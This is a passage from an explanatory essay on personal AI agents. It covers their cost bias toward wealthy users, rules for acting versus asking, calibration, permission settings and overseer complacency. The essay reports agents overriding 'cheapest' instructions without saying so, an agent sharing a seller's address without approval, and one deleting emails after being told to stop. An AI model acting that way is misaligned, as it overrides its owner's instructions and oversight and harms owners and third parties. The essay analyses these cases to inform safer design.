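Blocking the financial part of the profile almost eliminated the gap, but blocking other parts often didn't help and sometimes widened it. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see a user's employment, its insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month. Providing only the inbox, without the profile, reduced the flight gap by about two-thirds on average. With only subject lines, no model had a significant gap. But when Claude Opus 4.8 could open just two emails, its flight gap was $248, compared with $59 when it could read the whole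 inbox. The researchers suspect that models open the financial emails first, and that the rest of the inbox then dilutes the effect.

Even when users asked for the cheapest flight, some models still recommended more expensive ones to wealthy users than to poor users. For these requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. In one case, an agent that was asked for the most affordable fare found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class seat, although a $91 economy ticket was available. Setting a dollar limit, such as "under $200", almost closed the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

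These figures are averages over lists of five recommendations, not amounts that anyone spent. The study had no real users, and it tested only two levels of wealth, with one exchange per trial. The agents couldn't earn commissions, so a seller's incentives can't explain the results.

### A wrong prediction, or a correct one used against an instruction

When a wealthy user simply asks for a flight, a more expensive recommendation may be a reasonable prediction of what they would choose. Wealthier people probably do pay for better seats more often, and Priyanshu and colleagues say they can't tell whether the recommendations would have made users better or worse off. The users were invented, so they had no real preferences to compare the recommendations with. But wealth is weak evidence about an individual, and some people are wealthy partly because they always buy the cheapest ticket. An agent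 that relies on wealth repeats the stereotyping that Peng and colleagues found in digital twins. It could probably avoid many of these errors by using records of its owner's past flights.

An agent can predict its owner's habits correctly and still overrule her stated wishes. If eight out of ten tickets a hydrologist has bought were flexible, an agent may be right to expect her to buy another, but it should not buy a $420 flexible ticket when she has asked for the cheapest. More data on her past purchases wouldn't correct this mistake and would only make the agent more confident in making it. A developer who scored the agent by how well it matched those purchases would count the ticket as a success.

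The researchers suggest that the models may have taken "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone of the user's means, which would be a less damning explanation. People do speak loosely, and few would want an agent to add two stops to save them $4. An agent needs to know something about its owner to handle such cases sensibly. But being free to choose a $99 flight over a $95 one when asked for the "cheapest" doesn't justify spending $601 when a $91 ticket is available.

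### Sharing the owner's decision or her reasons

Two agents can make the same decision for different reasons. Suppose a colleague invites a hydrologist to an evening panel on flood insurance. One agent declines because she wants to keep her evenings free, and another declines because it has inferred that she dislikes the colleague. If the colleague then suggests lunch, the first agent will accept and the second will refuse.

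Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked which kind of agreement people want from an AI adviser. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in Britain and the United States, then had each person read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three advisers answered each dilemma. The first recommended the option the participant's values favoured and argued from those values, the second recommended the same option for other reasons, and the third argued from the participant's values but recommended the other option.

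Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser who shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40%), followed by the adviser who matched both their decision and their values (31%) and the one who matched only their decision (29%). When two advisers recommended the same favoured option, sharing the participant's reasons made no detectable difference, so the result doesn't show that people simply care more about reasons than decisions. Participants may have wanted a second opinion that took their values seriously. The questionnaire may also have sometimes misjudged which option they preferred, in which case the adviser who seemed to disagree was recommending what they wanted.

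Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would do. They no longer preferred a dissenting adviser, and none of the three was reliably ahead. They chose to have no adviser 12% of the time when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for review, and 38% when it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical. The questions about consulting and acting used the same six situations, but the drafting questions used different ones. An owner who likes talking a decision over with an agent may still not want the agent to make it.

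### Correcting the owner or copying her mistakes

The case for overriding habits is that people regret many of them. If the hydrologist pays every month for a streaming service she never opens, an agent that copies her will renew it for years, and she may never see the reminder that might have prompted her to cancel if she managed the account herself.

The case against correcting the owner's habits is that someone has to decide which ones are mistakes. Perhaps the owner buys flexible tickets because she once couldn't get home in time for a funeral. She hasn't needed to change a ticket since, but she may still find the reassurance worth the money. An agent that sees only the unused flexibility would buy cheaper fixed tickets and count the difference as a saving. It would also replace her judgement with assumptions that its developer chose and that she has probably never seen.

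Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an agent that scores every outcome by what it believes a person really wants will usually rate replacing her imperfect choices with better ones as a gain. In their words, it "would take control away from an irrational human". Their mathematics doesn't count this as a loss because it can't yet represent self-determination. The agent could be entirely right about what she wants and still leave her with no say in her own affairs.

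Neither argument justifies ignoring a clear instruction about an ordinary purchase. The hydrologist asked for the cheapest flight, so her agent should choose the $95 ticket. It can use her habits for things she didn't mention, such as an aisle seat. It can also offer its guess about what she would prefer on reflection as advice: "There's a direct flight for $180, and you're speaking that afternoon." She can then reconsider her instruction or ignore the advice. An agent that bought the $180 ticket without telling her might have made the better choice, but it would never find out whether she agreed with the reason.

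The question is harder when an owner has given two conflicting instructions. In January she might tell the agent not to let her spend more than $200 on any flight, then in March tell it to buy a $420 ticket. The later instruction normally replaces the earlier one, but she may have given the first because she expected to give the second.

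## When the agent should act and when it should ask

If the hydrologist set a $200 limit in January and asks for a $420 ticket in March, her agent can settle the matter by asking, "This is over your limit. Shall I buy it anyway?" Asking works for almost any doubtful decision, but an agent that always asked would leave her with much of the work she wanted to delegate. Designers of learning agents therefore need a rule for when the agent may act without asking.

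### Two confidence thresholds

In Pattie Maes's 1994 design, the user sets a "tell-me" threshold and a higher "do-it" threshold. When the agent's confidence in its prediction is below both, it only keeps watching. When its confidence is between the two, it suggests an action and waits for the user to confirm. When its confidence is above the "do-it" threshold, it acts. Its confidence rises when it has many stored examples, when the closest ones strongly resemble the new message, and when the user did the same thing in all of them.

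Suppose the hydrologist sets her thresholds at 50% and 90%. If the agent estimates a 57% chance that she would accept the flood insurance panel, it would suggest accepting and wait for her answer. If a student asks for a copy of one of her papers, and she has agreed to forty such requests, the agent might be 97% confident she would agree, so it would send the paper without asking.

Users can easily understand these thresholds, but a single pair doesn't account for some mistakes being more harmful than others. A user could set separate thresholds for different actions, but she would need a way to choose the numbers.

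### Weighing mistakes against interruptions

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email, estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something because of it, and could open her calendar and fill in the appointment. Horvitz proposed choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing by comparing their expected utilities. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

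Let p be the probability that the predicted action is the right one. Suppose a right action is worth 2 to the owner, a mistake costs c, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 0.5 for the interruption and always leads to the right action, so it is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Acting alone is worth 2p − c(1 − p), which gives these values:

| Agent's confidence | Acting, if a mistake costs 3 | Acting, if a mistake costs 50 | Asking |
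|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00 | −8.40 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.50 | −3.20 | 1.50 |
| 95% | 1.75 | −0.60 | 1.50 |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| 99.5% | 1.98 | 1.74 | 1.50 |

Acting alone is better than asking when (1 − p)(2 + c) is less than 0.5. Here 1 − p is the chance of a mistake, 2 is the value of the right action, which is lost if the agent makes a mistake, and c is the damage from the mistake. If the damage is 3, the agent should act alone when the chance of a mistake is below 0.5/5, or 10%. If the damage is 50, the chance has to be below 0.5/52, so the agent needs to be just over 99% confident.

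Doing nothing is never the best choice here because asking is always worth 1.5. But if the agent could reach the hydrologist only by phoning her during a lecture, the greater disruption would subtract 2.5, and asking would be worth −0.5. The agent should then act if it is more than 60% confident when a mistake would subtract 3, or more than 96% confident when a mistake would subtract 50. Otherwise it should do nothing.

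Horvitz also designed LookOut to be useful even when it was uncertain. If it couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it could show the user the relevant week instead of filling in an appointment. It also waited before offering help, longer after a long message, so that the user had time to read. For the panel, an agent could add a provisional calendar entry for Thursday evening and draft a reply. This completes most of the task, and only the owner sees it.

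The agent should sometimes act even when it has low confidence in its prediction. It may be unable to predict whether the hydrologist would pick the 10:15 train or the 10:30 because she doesn't care which she takes. A wrong guess would then hardly matter to her, and being asked would annoy her more. The agent therefore has to estimate both how likely a mistake is and how much she would mind it, and her past choices are less useful for the second estimate.

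### What overconfidence costs

An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and similarly at every other level. Suppose a correct decision gains 2 points, a mistake loses 3, and asking gains 1.5. An agent that reports 95% confidence in a group of decisions calculates an average gain of 1.75 from acting alone, so it doesn't ask. If it gets only 80% of those decisions right, its average gain is 1.0, which is less than it would have gained by asking.

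When mistakes are more serious, much smaller errors in confidence do more damage. If a mistake loses the owner 50, an agent that is 99.5% confident but right 95% of the time expects to gain 1.74 per decision but loses 0.6 on average, so its owner would have been better off if it had done nothing. An underconfident agent loses at most 0.5 per decision by asking too often.

Designers can therefore add a safety margin with little loss, by having the agent ask even when acting alone seems slightly better. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and loses 50 for each mistake. If it is right 99.1% of the time, it gains about 153 by acting alone and 150 by asking. If its true accuracy is 98%, acting alone gains only 96.

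Research on calibration has mostly used questions with known answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models' probabilities matched their accuracy well on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that a well-calibrated model became clearly less calibrated after further training to make it a helpful assistant. Neither result shows whether a model's confidence is lower when it is more likely to misjudge a particular person.

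*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested whether language models could judge people's preferences from descriptions of those people. The models' agreement with the people's real preferences was low and inconsistent. When the models were also allowed to state their certainty, agreement rose above 80% on questions with two possible answers where they reported high certainty.

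So the models' confidence gave some indication of when they might be wrong. But if an agent's most confident predictions are right 80% of the time, the rule lets it act alone only when the harm from a mistake is below 0.5, no more than the harm from the interruption. The models were also much older than those in today's personal agents. Newer ones may be better calibrated, though the interview twins' accuracy barely changed between a 2024 model and a 2026 one.

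The digital twins' tendency to answer like a generic person could also make an agent overconfident. It might report 95% confidence that the hydrologist will accept, based only on what most people in her position would do.

An owner can't easily check for herself whether the agent's confidence is justified. If it makes 300 decisions of one kind without a mistake, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate on them is below 1%. But if the decisions are about invitations and she receives 30 a year, reaching 300 takes ten years, and her preferences may well change in the meantime. A company could pool the records of many owners and get an answer within days, but the result would describe the average owner.

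### What the rule leaves out

A designer can account for actions that can't be undone by assigning a large penalty to mistakes, but the calculation still assumes the agent has to decide now. The colleague doesn't need an answer about the panel until Wednesday. If the agent waits until Tuesday, the hydrologist may mention the panel or make other plans for that evening, and the agent can still send either reply. If it accepts now and later learns that she doesn't want to go or has other plans, she will have to withdraw and apologize.

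The agent can keep some of this flexibility by holding each outgoing email for an hour. Suppose the hydrologist would catch half of its mistakes in that hour, and her loss from each of those would be 0.5 instead of 3. The average loss per mistake is then 1.75, and the threshold for acting alone falls from 90% to 87%. The delay doesn't help with mistakes she misses, and some of those, such as giving a stranger her home address, can't be undone.

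The example also includes only the owner's gains and losses. If a mistaken acceptance means a loss of 3 for the hydrologist and 10 for her colleague, who has to find another speaker at the last minute, counting both raises the threshold from 90% to about 97%. The agent has little evidence about the colleague's losses, because its record is about the hydrologist and people who suffer from someone else's mistake often don't complain.

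Small risks also add up. An agent that makes 200 decisions a month and gets 99% of them right will make two mistakes in an average month and has an 87% chance of making at least one. If the harms simply add together, the rule already accounts for this. The rule fails when actions that look harmless separately do damage in combination. Thirty purchases of $15 each would all pass under a $20 limit and cost $450. An agent might also tell one person where its owner lives and another that she is away all week.

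Mistakes also tend to come in groups. If the owner model wrongly records that the hydrologist likes evening events, the agent will keep accepting them until somebody corrects the record. A limit on total spending or new commitments per week would prevent some of this damage, even if the agent is overconfident about each decision.

### Permission settings in dots and Muse

The products on sale mostly decide when to ask by the type of action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, which covers ChatGPT in general rather than dots in particular, describes up to four settings for a connected app. "Always ask" requires approval even to read information. "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but makes it ask before changing anything. "Allow low-risk actions" lets it make minor changes without asking, but riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. "Allow all actions" removes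 the extra prompts for everything the app supports.

An owner can't choose the last option as the standard setting for a whole account, but may be able to choose it for an individual app. When ChatGPT does ask, it shows a card describing the proposed action. The owner can refuse, approve it once, or in some cases approve future actions too. OpenAI treats an action as riskier if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or would be hard to undo. Its examples include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase.

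These criteria account for irreversibility, which the simple rule handles badly, but not for how confident the agent is about its owner's wishes. They treat an email the hydrologist would almost certainly send the same as one she has an even chance of sending. Likewise, OpenAI says ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check for every purchase, however small or predictable. Ignoring confidence protects owners from overconfident agents, but it also leads agents to ask questions with obvious answers.

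Some approvals cover more than one action. Since 2 December 2026, a dot can sign in to a website with a saved password once its owner approves. It then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the browser's cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). If the hydrologist approves a login so that her dot can check a seat number, the dot still has access to the airline account afterwards. The login approval doesn't prevent it from changing her booking, though other safeguards may.

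Owners can also intervene after a dot has started work. They can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that a new activity view also lets them watch, stop or redirect its background tasks. These controls help with long tasks but are much less useful for an email that the dot writes and sends in two seconds.

Muse makes standard requests for approval, and its owners can also tell it in conversation to check with them first. One seller did this after a buyer had already come to his building.

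### The Knight Institute's levels of autonomy

Permission settings decide individual actions, but they also determine the owner's general role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, classifies agents by that role. Applied to the panel, its five levels look like this:

| Level | Owner's role | How the agent would handle the invitation |
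|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It shows her calendar when she asks, and she decides and replies |
| 2 | Collaborator | It drafts a reply while she checks the date, and she can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | It asks what matters to her about the invitation, then deals with it |
| 4 | Approver | It decides to accept, writes the reply and asks her to confirm |
| 5 | Observer | It accepts, and she can only read the log or switch the agent off |

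Whether the owner acts as a consultant or an approver matters most when the agent predicts her decisions. A consultant gives her preferences before the agent has settled on an answer, while an approver sees an answer the agent has already chosen. A hydrologist who would have suggested a daytime slot if asked an open question might still approve a polite acceptance the agent had drafted for a different time.

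The essay defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Autonomy is also separate from the range of things an agent can do. A program that can use only a calculator may run unattended for months, while one with access to a bank account may need approval for every step. An owner can therefore protect her bank account either by making the agent ask before using it or by denying the agent access.

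Dots and Muse are closest to level 4 when they act, but no single level fully describes them. A dot reads connected apps in the background without asking, and its owner can redirect a task while it is running. An agent that followed Horvitz's rule would vary more, moving between levels 4 and 5 from one email to the next as its confidence and the stakes changed.

The essay also proposes certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find that level, testers would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually add human involvement until it succeeded often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish the work, but not whether the owner would have wanted a say. Unless the testers count an unwanted decision as a failure, an agent that could sell a sofa from start to finish without help would reach level 5, even if the owner would have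 wanted a say in the sale.

Approval at level 4 also depends on whether owners read the requests and whether the agent knows when to make them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists both as open problems. An agent told to ask before "consequential" actions may not recognise them.

### A buyer at the door

In September 2026, Matt Robb posted screenshots of a Facebook Marketplace sale that Muse, an AI agent, had handled for him. By his account, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out his address and arranged a pickup without his realising that anyone was coming. The buyer came to his building and waited. Robb learned about it only when Muse told him afterwards, and he then instructed it not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him, according to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*.

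David Singleton, of Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that Meta's own investigations of similar earlier reports had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. When Sood wrote about the incident on 28 September, Meta was still investigating Robb's case. The screenshots didn't show whether Muse had gone beyond its permissions or had acted on an approval that Robb had already given without seeing what it covered.

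Those two explanations need different fixes. If Muse had no permission, its software failed to stop an action that needed approval. If Robb approved something broad, such as handling the sale, the request probably didn't make the consequences clear. A yes to "Complete the sale?" could authorise the same steps as a yes to "Give this buyer your address and have him come tonight?", but the second question is much harder to misunderstand.

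A single approval for the whole sale would also cover decisions with very different stakes. Telling buyers that the item is still available risks almost nothing. A minimum price set in advance limits how much a bad negotiation can cost. Giving out an address can't be undone, and agreeing on a time commits both the seller and the buyer. In this case, the buyer wasted a trip.

Better predictions might not have prevented the incident. Most people who sell something for collection give the buyer an address, so an agent could be 99% confident that the seller would agree, and be right, but the seller would still need to know that someone was coming. Instead of acting silently or asking first, an agent can act and tell the owner at once. A notice interrupts the owner less than a question because it doesn't need an answer. A notice would have been enough for the pickup time if Robb had seen it early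 enough to be at home, but the agent should have asked before sharing the address.

### When the agent loses or ignores an instruction

A rule about when to ask protects the owner only if the agent follows it. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in February 2026, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, began deleting her emails in bulk and continued after she told it to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal agent on one's own computer.

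An agent can lose an instruction to confirm first because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. When a task runs long, the software may summarize the earlier text to make room, and the summary may leave out a sentence such as "check with me before you delete anything". Lambert describes this as a general weakness of instructions in prompts and doesn't say that it caused the deletions. A lost instruction could explain why Yue's agent started without asking, but not why it continued after a new and explicit order to stop.

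Lambert argues that the model shouldn't be responsible for enforcing its own limits. For his own assistant, he put the controls in the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out its requests. If the harness won't delete an email until the owner presses a button, the model can't delete it without approval, even if it fails to ask. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise lists a separate check before dots act. Such checks also matter because messages from outsiders may contain instructions the owner never gave.

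A harness can easily enforce the hydrologist's $200 limit, because a price is a number and a purchase is a distinct kind of request. A rule against giving strangers her address is harder to enforce. The address may appear in the middle of an ordinary email, and the same email might be fine if it went to a plumber she had hired. Enforcing the rule therefore requires a program that reads the message and predicts whether she would object.

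## How delegating changes what owners notice and choose

A safeguard that relies on asking the owner works only if she reads the question. The hydrologist will probably read her agent's first ten requests closely. After five hundred, nearly all of them sensible, she may approve the next one with little attention. The best measurements of how people supervise a machine that is usually right come from driving, where cameras can record the supervisor's hand and eye movements.

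### What drivers do as they get used to automation

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane at a chosen speed and slows it behind other vehicles. It has trouble with many common road features, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to study whether drivers stay attentive and ready.

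IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a study in which ten people spent a month driving a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist. By the end, they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

IIHS corrected these figures after finding errors in how it had coded the Volvo videos. It recoded them all and left out ten other volunteers who had driven a different make of car. Its first estimate for disengagement was lower, at more than twice the starting rate. With only ten drivers, one or two careless people can greatly change the result, and a 17-fold increase may start from a rate close to zero.

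IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises two later studies with similar results. In the first, 29 people each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks, and the researchers compared their behaviour on highways with Pilot Assist on and off. Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year study, so the researchers grouped the drivers by software version. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often when Pilot Assist was on.

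The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders. Its members were distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on, about equally in both halves of the month. The researchers had also begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, so they couldn't say whether the software explained the differences between the groups.

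Drivers decide when to switch automation on, and if they tend to do so on quiet stretches of road, some of the extra distraction may come from the easier driving. That would not readily explain why two of the groups became more distracted with practice.

In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored drivers' attention only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a short time, the car displayed a reminder. If the driver ignored it, the car gave a series of stronger alarms, then slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

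In a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first reminder. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough, which means many warnings interrupted people who were doing roughly what they should.

Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to stop reminders from escalating, but escalations alone are a misleading measure of how well they supervised the car. Around the time of each reminder, they now spent more time looking away from the road, doing other things, or driving with both hands off the wheel, and they took their hands off again sooner once the reminder stopped.

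### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automatic system less closely because one expects it to work. Some of this is reasonable, since an owner doesn't need to read an agent's thousandth reply to a request for a paper as carefully as the first. It becomes a problem when the owner's attention falls faster than the agent's error rate.

If an agent gets 5% of 1,000 actions wrong and its owner, still wary, catches 90% of the 50 mistakes, 5 get past her. If a better version gets only 1% wrong, but she has relaxed and catches only 30% of the 10 mistakes, 7 get past her. The agent now makes a fifth as many mistakes, yet more of them go uncorrected. She also notices only 3 mistakes instead of 45, which encourages her to relax further.

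A developer can't judge an approval system by the agent's accuracy alone. The harm depends on the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the owner misses, and that share may change when the error rate does.

### What carries over to an agent that sends email

The owner of a personal agent is in much the same position as those drivers. The agent does the work and is usually right, and she has little to do except confirm. Her confirmation may not show that she is paying attention. When ChatGPT Wallet prompts her for a face or fingerprint scan before a purchase, the scan establishes that she is present, much as a nudge of the steering wheel does. This protects her well against a thief who has her phone, but it doesn't show whether she read the total.

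Drivers also have stronger reasons to pay attention than most owners of email agents, because a driver who looks away at the wrong moment may die. IIHS's volunteers still looked away, so the risk of a mistake such as an unwanted dinner invitation probably won't keep owners watching their agents.

Other differences favour the email agent. A car can leave its lane within seconds, so its driver has to watch continuously, which is tiring and dull. The hydrologist has until Wednesday to answer the invitation to the flood insurance panel, so she can look through a day's proposed replies when it suits her. She can also undo many mistakes. A calendar entry is easy to delete, and she can usually withdraw from an accepted invitation with an apology.

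But mistakes by the hydrologist's agent are harder to see. A driver whose car drifts over the line can see it happen, and the fright may make her more careful. If the agent politely declines an invitation the hydrologist would have loved to accept, the organiser finds another speaker, and she may learn about it months later or never. Until then, the mistake gives her no reason to start checking the agent's decisions more carefully.

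The two situations therefore call for different safeguards. A car has to keep its driver's attention on the road the whole time. An agent's maker needs to alert the owner to a few actions while she can still do something about them, and to leave a record she can check later.

### Two readings of Anthropic's data on coding agents

Programmers have supervised agents at scale for longer than most people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with about 750 sessions.

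Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Owners may become less vigilant as they get tired of prompts, turn them off, and no longer see most of what the agent does. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. This rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sensible.

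Anthropic prefers the other reading, that experienced users supervise in a different, better-targeted way. Users who approve each step have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step before it happens, while those who let the agent run have to step in when they see it going wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting give this reading some support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to continue alone.

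Results inside Anthropic are also consistent with it. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models would produce the same pattern even if supervision had not improved, so these figures show that employees could intervene less without lowering the success rate, but not that they intervened at the right moments.

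The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Users who turn off approvals can no longer object by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt instead. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users catch fewer mistakes overall. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings push beginners towards approving each step.

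The comparison may also partly reflect differences between the users themselves. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning.

Neither number measures the share of the agent's mistakes that owners catch, which matters most for safety. A developer could estimate that share by occasionally inserting a harmless mistake, such as a draft addressed to the wrong person that the software would never send, and recording whether the owner objected. Owners would need to agree to this in advance, and some would find it irritating.

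Even if Anthropic's reading is right about programmers, it may not apply to owners of personal agents. Programmers can test whether code works before they release it. Anthropic warns that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower, or look different, where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it. Only the hydrologist has the knowledge to judge whether a reply is what she would have written, so no test can check this for her.

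Her agent's actions are also harder to undo than a coding agent's, because its main job is sending email, which a coding agent rarely does. Across nearly a million actions taken through Anthropic's interface for developers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and the company gives emailing a customer as its example of such an action.

Approving every step becomes impractical as agents take on more. In the same data, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, although Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude also paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses relieve the user of some supervision, provided the agent recognises when it is unsure. The rule for when to ask also depends on that ability.

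Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. The company sells the agent and benefits if it runs with fewer interruptions, so its advice deserves some suspicion. But the Tesla study supports it to a degree, since drivers who often had to signal that they were paying attention learned to give the signal without necessarily paying attention. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has tried to reduce the number of approval requests. A separate program reviews the actions that need judgement and blocks about 4% of them. It sends its reasons back to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at all. An owner who rarely gets a request may read it more carefully, but she depends on the reviewing program to pick the right ones to send her.

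### Project Deal and the bargains nobody checked

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which agents bought and sold employees' real belongings without the owners taking part. Beforehand, Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each person's answers became instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend.

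The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's Slack. Owners could not intervene, and the agents never went back to them for approval. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

The market ran four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller and weaker model. One of the all-Opus versions was real, but participants didn't learn which version counted until they had completed a survey. In the real version, agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The owners then met to exchange the goods. Agents made 782 deals across all four versions.

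Because chance decided who got the weaker model in the mixed markets, Anthropic could estimate what a better agent was worth:

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher, but possibly by chance |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
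| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, but possibly by chance |

The average price was $20.05 and the median was $12, so the weaker agent cost its owner about an eighth of the average price, whether she was buying or selling. The gap was much larger in some cases. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent got $35 for the same stone. The same buyer got the same broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

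The owners mostly didn't notice a difference between the deals made by Opus and those made by Haiku. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. The survey also showed them what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

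Owners may have had a moderate preference despite that split. With 28 people, the usual statistical test would have ruled out chance only if at least 20 preferred the same model, so the experiment could easily have missed such a preference. A fair price for a used plush toy is also hard to judge to within $2.50. In an ordinary market, owners would have had even less information, because they would have seen one outcome, with no parallel market to compare it with. Similarly, a wealthy owner whose shopping agent recommends more expensive flights doesn't see the list it would have shown someone else.

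Owners also had less influence than they might have expected. Some asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to open with very low offers. Aggressive instructions made no detectable difference to whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews. Anthropic notes that this conflicts somewhat with earlier research in which instructions did affect the results. Owners controlled their agent's bargaining style but not its model, and at least in this market, the model mattered more.

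One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic called this uncanny because the agent had modeled his taste so accurately from so little information. The agent correctly predicted which snowboard he would choose but was wrong that he would buy one that week, apparently because it had no information that he already owned one. A longer interview might have prevented the mistake. Asking him to approve the purchase would have prevented it too, because he would have seen the problem immediately.

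He would probably not have noticed that he was paying $2.45 too much. When owners approve deals, they are good at catching mistakes that conflict with something they know, such as what is in their garage or when their sister is visiting. They are unlikely to catch a slightly bad price or a slightly worse supplier, because they would have to do the research they delegated. If many such losses add up, a company comparing thousands of deals can find them much more easily than any owner can. Who bears the loss from a bad deal that nobody noticed is a legal question.

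Participants enjoyed the experiment, and 46% of those who answered said they would pay for a similar service. But they were colleagues who had volunteered, and they were trading small items with $100 from their employer. The market wasn't especially competitive, and no seller was trying to trick the agents. Strangers with money at stake would have more reason to exploit an agent its owner doesn't watch.

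### Delegating by rules, by examples or by goals

Delegation can change what an owner asks for as well as what she notices. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used an established task for measuring cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

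In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those who delegated gave their instructions in one of three ways:

| Method | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
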